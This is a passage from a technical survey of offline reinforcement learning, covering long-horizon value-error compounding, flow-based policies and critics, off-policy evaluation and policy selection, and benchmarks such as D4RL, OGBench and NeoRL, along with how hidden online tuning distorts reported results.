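3. states the agent itself reached when it ran.

In many of the environments, the third error fell during online training while the other two stayed flat. The third was also the best predictor of return. Park and colleagues infer that current methods may already do about as well as they can on states like those in the dataset, and that the remaining losses in performance come from unfamiliar states.

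Online training mostly adds data from states the agent visits, so we would expect the error to fall there first, which weakens the inference. An error that stays flat on the dataset's states may also still be large. Distance from an expert's action is an imperfect measure of error too, because several different actions may be equally good. Still, the pattern fits Stéphane Ross's theorem on how a cloned policy's mistakes compound.

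One remedy is to collect broader data. When Park and colleagues added more noise to the expert that generated the dataset, IQL agents generally improved, even though the recorded actions got worse. The other remedies change the policy during deployment, using a critic that stays fixed:

- On-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX) takes the policy's action and moves it a little in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, a ← a + β ∇Q(s, a). If the estimate rises by 5 per unit of action and β is 0.02, the action moves by 0.1.
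- Test-time training (TTT) keeps updating the policy on the states it visits, maximising the critic's estimate with a penalty for moving away from the original offline policy.

OPEX and TTT both improved on ordinary IQL and on best-of-N sampling in many of eight tasks, often by large margins. OPEX needs one extra line of code. It can help only where the critic generalises to unfamiliar states better than the policy does, which the offline data does not guarantee. TTT uses no new rewards, but it learns from states met in deployment, so it is not strictly offline.

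Cloned policies face the same danger, and some odd findings about them may be related. Park and Levine trained clones on simulated manipulation data that imitates human demonstrations. Success did not generally fall as the error on held-out data grew, and clones trained on 50,000 episodes did slightly worse than clones trained on 10,000 from the same source. One hypothesis is that an overfitted policy strays less because it closely follows the nearest recorded trajectory, though the evidence for this is indirect. Predicting several actions at a time still helped even with unlimited fresh data.

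### How value errors add up

Long tasks cause a further problem, this time in the critic. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*, derive it for a deterministic chain of H steps without discounting. Let Q(t) be the critic's value for the action at step t, and let e(t) be the amount by which it disagrees with its own next estimate:

e(t) = Q(t) − r(t) − Q(t + 1)

The true values satisfy the same equation with a disagreement of zero. Subtracting one from the other shows that e(t) is the value error at step t minus the value error at step t + 1. Adding these up to the end of the chain, where the value is known, gives

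value error at step t = e(t) + e(t + 1) + … + e(H − 1)

This is exact for any critic at any point in training. The training loss, however, measures only the average of e². If the disagreements have zero mean and are uncorrelated, their variances add, and the typical error at the start is

√(H × loss)

With a loss of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the typical disagreement is 0.1 and the error at the start is about 3.2. If all the disagreements have the same sign, the error is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. Xu and colleagues give an example of this in which every reward is negative, so a critic that shrinks its values towards zero is slightly too high at every step.

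Discounting caps the sum, because later disagreements count for less. With γ = 0.99, the uncorrelated error levels off at about 0.7. But a reward 1,000 steps away then has a weight of 0.00004, so the agent can hardly learn from it.

The more direct remedy is to bootstrap less often. With multi-step targets that use n recorded rewards, the chain has only H/n links. The price is bias, because the recorded actions in between may be poor and the target includes their consequences. Let A be the average loss in value from taking a recorded action instead of the policy's own. The squared error at the start is then approximately

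(H/n) × loss + (1 − 1/n)² × H² × A²

The table applies this to H = 1,000, assuming a loss of 0.01 for every n.

| Steps per target | A = 0 | A = 0.001 | A = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 9.9 |

Long n-step targets work much better than short ones when the recorded actions are nearly as good as the policy's, but much worse when those actions are even slightly poor. Real datasets usually contain stretches of both kinds, so no single n suits a whole dataset.

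### A billion transitions

If missing data were the whole problem, a large enough dataset should solve it. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* with up to a billion transitions per task, 1,000 times the usual size. A simulated arm had to move eight cubes or solve one of two button puzzles, and a humanoid had to cross a giant maze. To remove other difficulties, the researchers gave the agents exact positions instead of images, dropped goals that might need generalisation beyond the data, and collected the data with scripts that explored widely.

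None of the four standard methods (cloning, IQL, contrastive learning and SAC with a cloning penalty) solved all the tasks. All four failed completely on the eight-cube task, and their scores on the others often levelled off far below 100%. They scaled well with two cubes and a smaller puzzle, so the implementations and data scripts were probably sound. The researchers also tried networks with up to 591 million parameters, transformers, ten critics instead of two, and five times as much training on the largest datasets. Some of these changes helped in the humanoid maze, but none worked on every task.

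Park and colleagues isolated the cause with a toy problem called a "combination lock", in which the agent must choose the correct one of two actions in each of H states, and a wrong choice sends it back to the start. They compared one-step and 64-step Q-learning on data that covered every state and action. Both methods had similar training losses, but the one-step critic's value estimates were much less accurate, and its errors grew with the distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

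Their method, SHARSA, shortens the chain for both the critic and the policy. It uses flow policies, which are generative models that turn random noise into an output through several small steps and can represent several distinct choices. To act, it proceeds as follows:

1. A cloned flow policy proposes several subgoals, which are states the agent might reach n steps from now on its way to the goal.
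2. A critic, trained with SARSA on jumps of n steps, values each subgoal.
3. The agent adopts the subgoal with the highest value.
4. A second cloned flow policy chooses the actions that lead towards it.

With 1,000 steps and n = 50, the critic bootstraps 20 times. By the square-root rule, the error at the start falls from 3.2 to about 0.45 if the loss stays at 0.01. The policy's task also becomes simpler, because it never has to predict a first action directly from a distant goal.

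SHARSA and a variant that also ranks the low-level actions were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks. Multi-step targets alone improved SAC with a cloning penalty on many of the tasks. Splitting the policy into two levels also helped by itself, since on the eight cubes a two-level clone with no critic sometimes succeeded, while single-level policies never did. Replacing SARSA with IQL brought no gain. Choosing among proposed subgoals worked better than following the critic's gradient, especially on the puzzles, where a button is either on or off and the gradient between those states means little. The earlier advice to prefer policy gradients therefore applies to motor commands but not to every kind of decision.

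Even with a billion transitions, no method reached 100% on all four tasks, and SHARSA's scores did not always rise with more data. SHARSA also assumes that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal within each n-step segment.

### Choosing which targets to extend

Horizon-scalable Q-learning (HQL), the method of Xu and colleagues, drops that assumption by deciding separately for each recorded action. A clone proposes N actions in the same state. If the critic values the recorded action at least as highly as all of them, a gate c is 1 and the target continues along the trajectory. Otherwise c is 0 and the target stops there. In symbols, with Y for the target and V for the value of the policy's own choice:

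Y(t) = r(t) + γ V(t + 1) + γ c(t + 1) × [Y(t + 1) − Q(t + 1)]

Suppose the reward at this step is 0, γ is 1, and the policy's best action in the next state is worth 6. The critic values the recorded action in that state at 6.5, but the rest of the trajectory went better than expected, so its target is 9. The gate is open, and the target for the earlier action is 6 + (9 − 6.5) = 8.5. If the critic had valued the recorded action at 4, the gate would be closed and the target for the earlier action would be 6.

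The gate does not need an estimate of how likely the behaviour policy was to take an action. Earlier corrections of this kind require that estimate, which is not easy to get from a flow policy. However, the gate depends on how the critic ranks actions. If the critic overrates a proposed action, the target only becomes shorter, but if it overrates a poor recorded action, the bias returns.

Xu and colleagues tested HQL on the combination lock with some recorded actions replaced by wrong ones. The error of 64-step learning rose sharply with the share of wrong actions, while HQL's error stayed below that of both other methods at every length. On clean data, the one-step critic's error grew about a thousandfold between 512 and 4,096 states. Under the square-root rule, it would have grown by a factor of 2.8 if the loss had stayed constant, so training on the longer chains was probably also further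 from convergence.

In the robot experiments, 77% of HQL's targets covered a single step and none covered more than six, although the method allowed 16. If a recorded action is an ordinary draw from the clone, it beats four other draws only one time in five. Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to extending the right targets. Their comparison supports this, since the same algorithm without the gate did worst on average.

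HQL's headline scores were measured after a long period of online training. On six groups of tasks from OGBench, a collection of simulated mazes and manipulation problems, HQL reached 74% success after a million offline updates and a million online steps, against 49% for the best fixed-length method. At the end of the offline stage it averaged 40%, while two other methods for shortening the horizon averaged 34% and 21%. In the giant ant maze, it succeeded 1% of the time after offline training and 87% after online training. On the longer tasks that Park and Levine designed, a version of HQL that commits to 25 actions at a time reached 82% against 53%, also after online training and with a single random seed.

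### Flow-based policies and critics

Flow policies are hard to improve with a critic because the critic's gradient has to pass back through every step that turns noise into an action, which is often unstable. Researchers therefore distil the flow into a one-step policy, fine-tune the flow with a special loss, or leave it unchanged and adjust its output during deployment.

*QPILOTS* (2026) takes the last approach. At each small step of the flow, it estimates the final action, computes the critic's gradient there, and shifts the next step in that direction. It therefore never evaluates the critic on noisy intermediate actions, which the critic was not trained on. The table gives success rates in percent over 50 OGBench tasks.

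| Method | After offline training | After online training |
|---|---|---|
| ReBRAC, no flow policy | 40 | 64 |
| One-step copy of a flow (FQL) | 36 | 82 |
| Fine-tuned flow (QAM-E) | 46 | 85 |
| Best of 32 proposals, IQL critic | 34 | 49 |
| Steered flow (QPILOTS-M) | 48 | 90 |

The offline differences are modest. ReBRAC, which uses a much simpler policy, beat two of the four flow methods, and larger gaps appear only once the agents collect new data. Passing the gradient through the whole flow scored 11% offline. The researchers ran only their own method and copied the other scores from an earlier paper. The ranking also depends heavily on the task, since best-of-32 sampling did poorly overall but had the highest offline scores on both humanoid mazes. *Value Flows* (2025) samples from a clone offline and switches to a one-step policy online, where the strength of the constraint has to be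 adjustable.

Flows can also serve as critics. A flow critic starts from a random number and moves it step by step to a value estimate. Suppose the Bellman target is 10 and the random start is 2. Training teaches the network to output a speed of 8 at every point along the path, so that the estimate reaches 10 at time 1. If an error puts the estimate at 7 instead of 6 at the halfway point, the correct speed from there is (10 − 7)/0.5 = 6, which still leads to 10. An ordinary critic computes its estimate in one pass, so it cannot correct errors along the way.

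*What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (Agrawalla, Nauman and Kumar, 2026) tested the popular explanation that flow critics work because they learn the whole distribution of returns, as Value Flows does. A flow critic trained only on average targets beat a distributional one by 52% to 30% on a large humanoid maze and by 86% to 74% on the giant ant maze, and the two tied on two other tasks.

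Agrawalla and colleagues found more support for the self-correcting steps and for features that stay useful as the targets move. When they froze all but the last two layers halfway through offline training, ordinary critics collapsed, while flow critics kept improving. Flow critics were also less affected by random noise added to their targets. They recovered less consistently from errors in the early steps. Using outdated weights for the first quarter of the steps raised success from 72% to 84% on a two-cube task but cut it from 98% to 43% on a humanoid maze.

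The noise in that experiment averaged zero, whereas extrapolation error usually inflates the target. If the target in the earlier example were inflated from 10 to 13, a flow critic would arrive at 13 just as reliably, so it still needs a constraint or pessimism to prevent inflated values. The largest gains that Agrawalla and colleagues report, twice the performance and a fivefold reduction in data, came from online training that started with an offline dataset, where new experience can still correct the critic.

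## Evaluating and choosing policies without the environment

Almost every method described so far has a setting that someone must choose, such as the weight of a penalty or the number of critics. Training with several settings produces several policies, and the operator has to pick one to deploy. In supervised learning, one can measure each model's error on held-out data and keep the best. Held-out offline data cannot be used this way, because it records only what followed the behaviour policy's actions. If a candidate policy would give a patient a different dose from the one recorded, the data does not show what would have happened.

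Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data that other policies collected, so it faces the same distribution shift as training. Choosing the policy with the highest estimate also reintroduces the overestimation that comes from taking a maximum over noisy estimates. If 256 candidates are all worth 50 and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10, the highest estimate will be about 78.

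### Reweighting the recorded trajectories

Importance sampling gives more weight to recorded trajectories that the candidate policy π would have been more likely to produce than the behaviour policy β:

weight of a trajectory = product over its steps of π(a|s) / β(a|s)

estimated return = average over trajectories of weight × return

The estimate is correct on average if β gives some probability to every action that π might take. It needs no critic or bootstrapping. It also doesn't need the Markov assumption, which is an advantage with patient records.

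The drawback is variance. In the earlier two-action example from Jiang and Xie, each step at which the recorded action matches the candidate policy's doubles the trajectory's weight. A trajectory that agrees at all 20 steps has a weight of 2²⁰, or about a million, and every other trajectory has a weight of 0. Suppose the candidate's true return is 1 and the dataset has 10,000 trajectories. The estimates average 1, but no single estimate is useful. There is a 99% chance that no trajectory agrees throughout, which gives an estimate of 0, and otherwise the estimate is at least 105.

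Jiang and Xie bound the error by a term that grows with √(Cᴴ/n), where n is the number of trajectories, H is the number of steps and C is the largest ratio π/β at any step. When C = 1.05 and H = 20, no weight exceeds 2.7 and the method works well, but the candidate policy hardly differs from the behaviour policy.

A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, which keeps the estimate within the range of recorded returns but adds no information. The effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), measures how much information the weighted trajectories provide. It equals the number of trajectories if all weights are equal, and 1 if a single trajectory carries all the weight.

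Another variant weights each transition by d_π(s, a)/d_D(s, a), whose maximum is the concentrability coefficient. These weights are not multiplied across steps, but the evaluator has to learn them from the data.

### Learning a value for a fixed policy

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a new critic for each candidate policy:

1. Start with an arbitrary critic.
2. For each recorded transition, compute the target r + γ Q(s′, a′), where the candidate policy supplies a′.
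3. Fit a new critic to these targets by regression.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then average Q(s, a) over the recorded starting states, with the candidate's own action as a.

FQE keeps the policy fixed, so it doesn't search for overestimated actions. But the policy's next action a′ may still be missing from the data, and its estimated value enters the targets. In the earlier self-loop example, FQE for a policy that always chooses action 1.05 uses the same update as training did, so its estimate also diverges.

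Another way to evaluate a candidate policy is to train a network to predict the next state and reward, run the policy in this learned dynamics model, and average the simulated returns. Errors in the model compound over long simulations.

Doubly robust estimators combine a critic with importance weights. Suppose the task is a single decision, the candidate's action is worth 10, the critic values it at 8, and the behaviour policy takes it half the time. The estimator starts from 8 and adds weight × (reward − 8). This correction is 2 × 2 = 4 for half the records and 0 for the rest, so the estimates average 10. Over many decisions the weights multiply, and the correction becomes as noisy as importance sampling.

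### Ranking 256 policies

Most published work chooses settings by running the policies in a simulator. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well one can choose settings without a simulator. On each of ten simulated tasks, including controlling a humanoid from camera images, they trained 256 policies, each with behavioural cloning, the selective cloning method CRR, or D4PG, a relative of DDPG with no constraint. They ran every policy for 100 episodes to estimate its actual value.

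For each policy, the researchers computed simple statistics from either the critic from training or a new one from FQE. The average value of the policy's actions in the starting states ranked policies best, and the average over all recorded states ranked them slightly less well. A statistic that compares values on successful trajectories with values overall did worse still, even though they had chosen its success threshold to give the best results. The average temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the critic's estimate and its own target, ranked policies poorly.

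The critics from training overestimated the value of nearly every policy. On the humanoid tasks, they made D4PG look like the best algorithm when it was the worst. FQE reduced the overestimation but still overestimated D4PG on those tasks. For cloning and CRR, the rank correlation between FQE's estimates and the actual values exceeded 0.9 on most tasks, and the best of the five highest-ranked policies was often almost as good as the best policy overall.

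These results are encouraging for policies that stay near the data. They also mean that an offline comparison between a constrained and an unconstrained algorithm can favour the worse one, even when it ranks each algorithm's own policies roughly correctly.

### The DOPE benchmark

Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, built a standard test called DOPE, with 10 to 96 policies per task and at least 1,000 episodes to establish each one's true value. It uses three measures:

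- Absolute error is the distance between the estimated and the true value.
- Rank correlation compares the order of the estimates with the order of the true values.
- Regret at k is the true value of the best policy minus that of the best policy among the k with the highest estimates.

Suppose four policies have true values of 100, 90, 50 and 20, and an evaluator estimates them at 60, 70, 40 and 10. The average absolute error is 20 and the rank correlation is 0.8. Regret at 1 is 10, because the policy with the highest estimate is actually the second best. Regret at 2 is 0, because the best policy is among the two with the highest estimates. An evaluator can therefore have large errors and still be useful for drawing up a shortlist.

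One half of the DOPE benchmark is meant to be favourable to offline evaluation. Its data comes from the whole training history of online agents, and its candidate policies were trained offline on that data. The other half uses D4RL datasets, some of them narrow, and candidates that mostly come from separate online training. Fu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.69 for the first half and 0.25 for the second.

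FQE and learned models clearly beat the importance-weighting methods on the favourable half. On the D4RL half, FQE had the lowest absolute error and the lowest regret at 1, but importance sampling and doubly robust estimation ranked the policies better. No method was close to perfect on any measure, and none performed reliably when the dataset changed. On AntMaze, only importance sampling had a correlation consistently above zero.

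When FQE did badly, it severely overestimated poor policies, whereas a learned model that did badly gave all the policies similar values. Learned models have improved since. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) describes energy-based transition models as the state of the art on DOPE. These models score how plausible each next state is.

### Tuning the evaluator

FQE has its own hyperparameters, including network size, learning rate and training length. Paine and colleagues used default settings and left open how to tune them. New methods have the same problem. In *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026) mix one-step and two-step targets with an adjustable weight. They describe choosing that weight from offline data as a separate model-selection problem, and study a range of weights instead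 of selecting one.

The obvious way out is to prefer the critic with the smallest squared TD error on held-out transitions. It fails when outcomes are random. Let state S lead with equal probability to X or Y, with no reward. The next step ends the episode, with a reward of 10 from X and 0 from Y. With γ = 0.9, two critics compare as follows:

| | Value of S | Value of X | Value of Y | Average squared TD error |
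|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct critic | 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Wrong critic | 4.5 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 5.6 |

The correct critic's target in S is either 9 or 0, so its error there is always 4.5 even though its values are right. The wrong critic has a lower error because it gives X and Y closer values.

Ideally, one would measure each candidate critic's Bellman error, the gap between the critic's value and the average target, which is zero everywhere for the correct critic. But estimating the square of this error without bias generally requires two independent outcomes of the same action in the same state, which logged data with continuous states rarely contain. One can instead train another network to predict the average target for each candidate, but that network also needs tuning.

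Even the exact Bellman error can be misleading, as Biswas and colleagues also stress. With γ = 0.99, a critic that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 100 − 99 = 1. A critic that alternates between 2 too high and 2 too low along a trajectory is far more accurate, but its Bellman error is about 4.

### Comparing candidates in pairs

Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability*, found that comparing two candidates can be possible where scoring one alone is not. Their algorithm, BVFT (batch value-function tournament), looks for the value function of the best policy among a set of candidates:

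1. Take two candidates and round their outputs to a few levels.
2. Group all the recorded state-action pairs to which the first candidate gives the same rounded value and the second does too.
3. Average the first candidate's Bellman targets within each group, and measure how far its values are from these averages.
4. Repeat this against every other candidate and record the largest distance.
5. Choose the candidate whose largest distance is smallest.

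Each group pools many states, so it supplies the repeated outcomes that a continuous dataset lacks. In the example, S, X and Y form three groups. The average target in S is 4.5 for both critics, so the random outcomes no longer add to the correct critic's error. In X and Y the average targets are 10 and 0, so the wrong critic is off by 2.2 in each.

The grouping is reliable if one of the two candidates is correct. Comparisons between two wrong candidates may give meaningless results, but this doesn't matter because every wrong candidate is also compared with the correct one. There would not be enough data to group by all candidates at once. With ten levels per candidate, two candidates produce at most 100 groups, while 20 could produce 10²⁰.

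Xie and Jiang proved that BVFT finds a near-optimal policy if the candidates include a nearly correct value function. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but it also grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁸, which is 10¹⁶ when γ = 0.99. The data must also give every action a minimum probability in every state and cover every state that any action can lead to. This condition is far stronger than covering one good policy, so the result does not contradict the impossibility theorems described earlier.

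van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, keep the tournament but drop the grouping. Their method, pairwise Bellman validation (PBV), chooses among critics for one fixed policy, such as FQE runs with different settings. It multiplies each TD error by a test function h(s, a) before averaging, instead of squaring it. Random outcomes then cancel, as the errors of −4.5 and +4.5 in S do.

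The ideal test function would be the candidate's own error, because the average would then measure the size of that error. Nobody knows the error, but the difference between candidates i and j equals it exactly when j is correct. Each candidate therefore faces all the others, with h = Qᵢ − Qⱼ, and its score is the worst result:

score(i) = max over j of { |average of h × (Qᵢ(s, a) − r − γ Qᵢ(s′, a′))| − ¼ |average of h × (h(s, a) − γ h(s′, a′))| }

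The method picks the candidate with the lowest score. The subtracted term matters when no candidate is exactly right, because without it a very bad opponent could give the best candidate a high score. In the example, the wrong critic scores 1.8 and the correct one scores 0.

For the selected critic, van der Laan and colleagues prove that with high probability

error ≤ error of the best candidate + (2/κ) × Bellman error of the best candidate + (constant/κ) × √(log K / n)

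for K candidates and n independent held-out transitions. The constant κ is positive only under a condition on how the data relates to the policy. If the policy itself collected the data, κ is at least 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.99 the factor 2/κ may be as large as 200. Under distribution shift κ need not be positive at all. The error here is also an average over recorded state-action pairs, which may not include the actions the policy would take. A second version weights the transitions towards those the policy would produce and needs no κ, but it has to estimate the weights, and a further tournament selects among those estimates.

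The table shows the average error in the estimated policy value after each method chose a critic. LSTD-Tournament, a 2025 predecessor, uses the candidates as test functions. The first two columns give errors in units of return on variants of Hopper. The third covers 220 combinations of DOPE policies and D4RL datasets and gives errors as a share of the gap between the best and worst policy.

| Method | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DOPE policies |
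|---|---|---|---|
| PBV | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| PBV with weights | 2.31 | 5.25 | 0.598 |
| LSTD-Tournament | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

The tournaments were much better than squared TD error on Hopper, and PBV was the best or nearly the best of them. On the DOPE policies, the tournaments all did about equally badly. Someone who knew the values of the best and worst policies could keep the error to at most 0.5 by always guessing the midpoint. A better selection rule cannot help much if all 60 FQE candidates are inaccurate.

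### A water plant and a bus route

Two applied studies from 2026 used simpler selection methods. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with sensor logs from a water treatment plant in Alberta to choose the learning rate of an agent that would keep learning after deployment. They built models of the plant from the logs and let the agent learn in them.

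Two of the models were neural networks, and their simulated sensor readings tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps. The other two looked up the most similar recorded moments and replayed what had followed, which kept them within the data. They produced realistic membrane-pressure readings over 30,000 steps and generally ranked the learning rates in the right order. To be cautious, the researchers left out a different block of data for each of five copies of the model and judged each learning rate by its worst rank across the copies. However, the agent only predicted sensor readings and took no actions, so the study avoided the hardest part of off-policy evaluation, where a lookup model has no recorded outcome to replay for an action that nobody took.

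Shen, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, used many hyperparameter settings to train policies that hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced. They ranked the policies by the critic's average value at the end of training, and the rank correlation with actual return was 0.67. Unlike the critics in the study by Paine and colleagues, these critics all underestimated the return, probably because the data mostly showed buses running badly.

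Much of that correlation came from the difference between policies that had learned to control the buses and those that had not. For the five policies with the highest critic values, the spread of the gaps between buses was 98 to 125 seconds, compared with 96 for the best policy overall. The researchers suggest running each of the five for a day and keeping the best. Both the training data and the test runs came from a simulator fitted to a real route in Chengdu, so nobody has yet checked the ranking on actual buses.

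### Using an offline estimate

An offline estimate is better evidence for rejecting a policy than for deploying one. The bus study and the experiments by Paine and colleagues both support using it to discard failed training runs and shortlist policies. The estimated value is much less reliable, so an estimate of 80 for a new policy is not a reason to switch from current practice with a measured value of 75.

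The ranking is less trustworthy the further the candidate policies stray from the data. A rough measure of this distance is the share of a candidate's actions to which a clone of the behaviour policy assigns low probability. For importance sampling, the effective sample size is a more direct measure. van der Laan and colleagues suggest discarding estimated weights whose effective sample size is below 1% or 5% of the data. Comparing FQE with a learned model also helps, since they tend to fail in different ways. Agreement between them is only partly reassuring, because both are trained on the same records and lack the same outcomes.

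If some trials are possible, they are best used on the shortlisted policies. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* treats offline estimates as generally too unreliable for choosing which policy to deploy, and divides a limited number of trials between testing candidates and improving them. After each round of further training, the method forecasts the policy's performance from its recent results and switches if another candidate has a higher optimistic forecast. In simulated robot tasks, this consistently beat committing to one policy or dividing the trials equally among the candidates. If no trials are possible, as with many medical treatments, the safer choice is a candidate that departs from current practice only where the records contain many examples of the alternative.

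## Benchmarks and hidden online tuning

Researchers who work in simulators can avoid most of the difficulty of choosing a policy offline by running every candidate and keeping the best. The scores are accurate, but they often depend on dozens of trial runs that a hospital could not allow. Such comparisons favour algorithms that do well after a lot of tuning, and the benchmark data may differ from the data used in practice.

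### D4RL and its ceiling

When Fu and colleagues released D4RL in 2020, most offline experiments used data from partly trained online agents. They added features they expected in real logs, such as human demonstrations, rewards given only at the goal, and trajectories recorded for purposes other than the task. They used only simulators because testing on a real system would require new trials for every policy, and they considered off-policy evaluation too unreliable. A 2017 competition on placing advertisements relied on off-policy evaluation, and its top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline despite an enormous dataset.

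The algorithms of 2020 scored about the same on medium-expert datasets as on medium ones, except on Hopper, even though half of each medium-expert dataset came from an expert. Jackson and colleagues later reran ten algorithms, all published by 2023, on the same kinds of data. On Walker2d medium-expert, seven of the ten scored between 108 and 115, above expert level, and one of the seven was plain behaviour cloning. A task like this can no longer separate good methods from one another. Agents trained on wrong rewards can also score well on narrow data. None of the ten algorithms scored above 35 on the random datasets, but those datasets may not contain enough good behaviour to learn a much better policy.

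D4RL remains in use. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) tests on D4RL's medium and medium-expert data for the three running robots. *Minari* (2026), a public library of 338 datasets, includes 31 from D4RL and provides the script used to generate each dataset, so researchers can generate variants using a different policy.

### What OGBench and NeoRL make harder

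*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for goal-conditioned learning, in which the data has no rewards and the agent must learn to reach any state from any other. Its 85 datasets cover mazes, robot-arm tasks and drawing. The table compares it with the D4RL tasks that researchers had been using for the same purpose.

| | D4RL mazes and kitchen | OGBench |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps that solve the longest task | about 400 | about 3,000 |
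| Separate actions in the longest arm task, such as button presses | 4 | 24 |
| Random transitions | none | some mazes and all drawing tasks |
| Goals per evaluation | 1 | 5 |

Some OGBench mazes supply only short trajectories, so the agent has to stitch together up to eight of them. Fu and colleagues designed AntMaze to test stitching, but Park and colleagues classify it as a task that does not test stitching. This weakens the usual reading of AntMaze scores as evidence of stitching.

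The random mazes contain teleporters that sometimes lead to a dead end. Methods that learn only state values did poorly in these mazes because they tend to overestimate actions that sometimes succeed by luck. On the large ant maze, the success rate of a hierarchical method of this kind fell from 91% to 42% when the maze had teleporters. Contrastive learning, which estimates the value of actions under the behaviour policy, fell less, from 83% to 53%.

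Park and colleagues also show that the choice of goals can change how methods rank. On D4RL's large ant maze, which has a single goal, a goal-conditioned version of implicit Q-learning (IQL) scored 64%, while a method that learns distances between states scored 37%. With five goals in the same maze layout, the IQL version scored 34% and the distance-learning method 75%. The dataset also changed, so the goals may not explain the whole reversal.

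To create tasks for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, researchers fix one goal and add rewards to the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes a set of 50 such tasks as common in earlier studies. Some now leave little room for improvement. In 2026, for example, the flow critics of Agrawalla and colleagues reached 94% success on a medium humanoid maze.

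NeoRL (Qin et al., 2021) has smaller datasets and more varied tasks. According to Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, NeoRL's datasets come from policies of low, medium and high skill and hold about 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trajectories. Besides robots, the benchmark covers stock trading, building energy use and an industrial control problem. The trading task has 30 action dimensions, compared with 3 for Hopper.

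### How online tuning entered offline research

Fu and colleagues foresaw that tuning in the simulator would lead to unrealistic expectations, so they divided D4RL's tasks into training tasks for tuning and evaluation tasks for measuring final performance only. In most later papers, researchers instead tried many settings on each task and reported the best result, often without stating how many they had tried.

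Suppose algorithm A scores 70 with any setting, while algorithm B scores 100 with one setting in five and 30 with the rest. If a researcher tries n random settings of B and keeps the best, the expected score is 100 − 70 × 0.8ⁿ. This is 44 for one setting, 64 for three, 71 for four and 92 for ten. A researcher who tries ten settings will report that B is much better than A, but an operator who can try only one would get a higher expected score with A.

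Kurenkov and Kolesnikov proposed reporting the whole curve. A researcher trains N policies with different settings, runs them all, and calculates the expected best score among B policies drawn at random, for each B up to N. This needs no extra training. They applied it to published NeoRL results for Hopper, given here as raw returns:

| Algorithm | 1 policy | 2 policies | 4 policies | 8 policies | All settings | Settings tried |
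|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | – | – | 2,179 | 3 |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 | 30 |
| BCQ | 1,325 | 1,605 | 1,826 | 1,986 | 2,062 | 12 |
| CRR | 1,013 | 1,339 | 1,545 | 1,636 | 1,668 | 12 |
| MOPO | 11 | 18 | 30 | 46 | 78 | 30 |

A conventional paper would report only the "All settings" column, where CQL is far ahead, but cloning does best for anyone who can run no more than four policies. The column compares the best of 30 CQL policies with the best of three clones, so CQL's lead partly reflects a larger search.

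In their own experiments on the trading, energy and industrial tasks, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov gave cloning, CQL and TD3+BC the same number of hyperparameter settings. Cloning was again competitive at small budgets. These results suggest that cloning is a safe choice compared with algorithms from 2019 to 2021. The evidence is weaker for later algorithms because the experiments did not include IQL or ReBRAC.

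They measure the budget in policies rather than episodes and assume that running a policy reveals its true value. In their experiments, each score came from 100 episodes and three training seeds. Evaluating four policies that thoroughly could take hundreds of episodes on a real system.

### A budget measured in episodes

Jackson and colleagues trace much of the confusion to papers that solve different problems under the same name. They distinguish four:

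1. **Zero-shot:** train one policy offline and deploy it unchanged.
2. **Selection before deployment:** train several policies, test them in a limited number of episodes, and deploy the best.
3. **Selection after deployment:** train several policies, deploy one, and switch between them according to how they perform in use.
4. **Offline-to-online:** train one policy offline and continue training it on new data.

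Many papers present their results as purely offline but in effect use online episodes to select a policy before deployment, without stating a limit on how many. They also often list different hyperparameters for each dataset. Jackson and colleagues argue that this amounts to proposing a new method for every task, and define a method as an algorithm together with one fixed range for each hyperparameter.

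Their protocol measures performance against the number of test episodes:

1. Sample hyperparameters from the method's fixed range and train 20 policies.
2. Run each policy for many episodes and store the returns.
3. Draw eight of the policies at random and simulate a tuning process. At each step, a bandit algorithm chooses a policy to test and receives one of its stored returns. It favours policies with high average returns and those it has tested little.
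4. After each simulated episode, record the true average return of the policy that currently looks best.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 500 times and average the results.

None of the ten algorithms tested did well on all nine D4RL datasets. Three of the datasets came from running robots, three from a robot hand's pen task, two from mazes and one from a kitchen task. ReBRAC, which constrains both the actor and the critic, had the top score at some budget on five datasets, and IQL did so on four. Each was worse than other methods on some of the other datasets.

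The three model-based methods, which train a policy inside a learned model of the environment, did much worse. Outside the running-robot tasks, none ranked above sixth of ten or beat behavioural cloning at any budget. Their original papers had tested them only on running and similar simulated robots. The code also gave them the simulator's own rule for when an episode ends, an advantage they would not have in a real deployment. Jackson and colleagues kept this rule so the results would be comparable.

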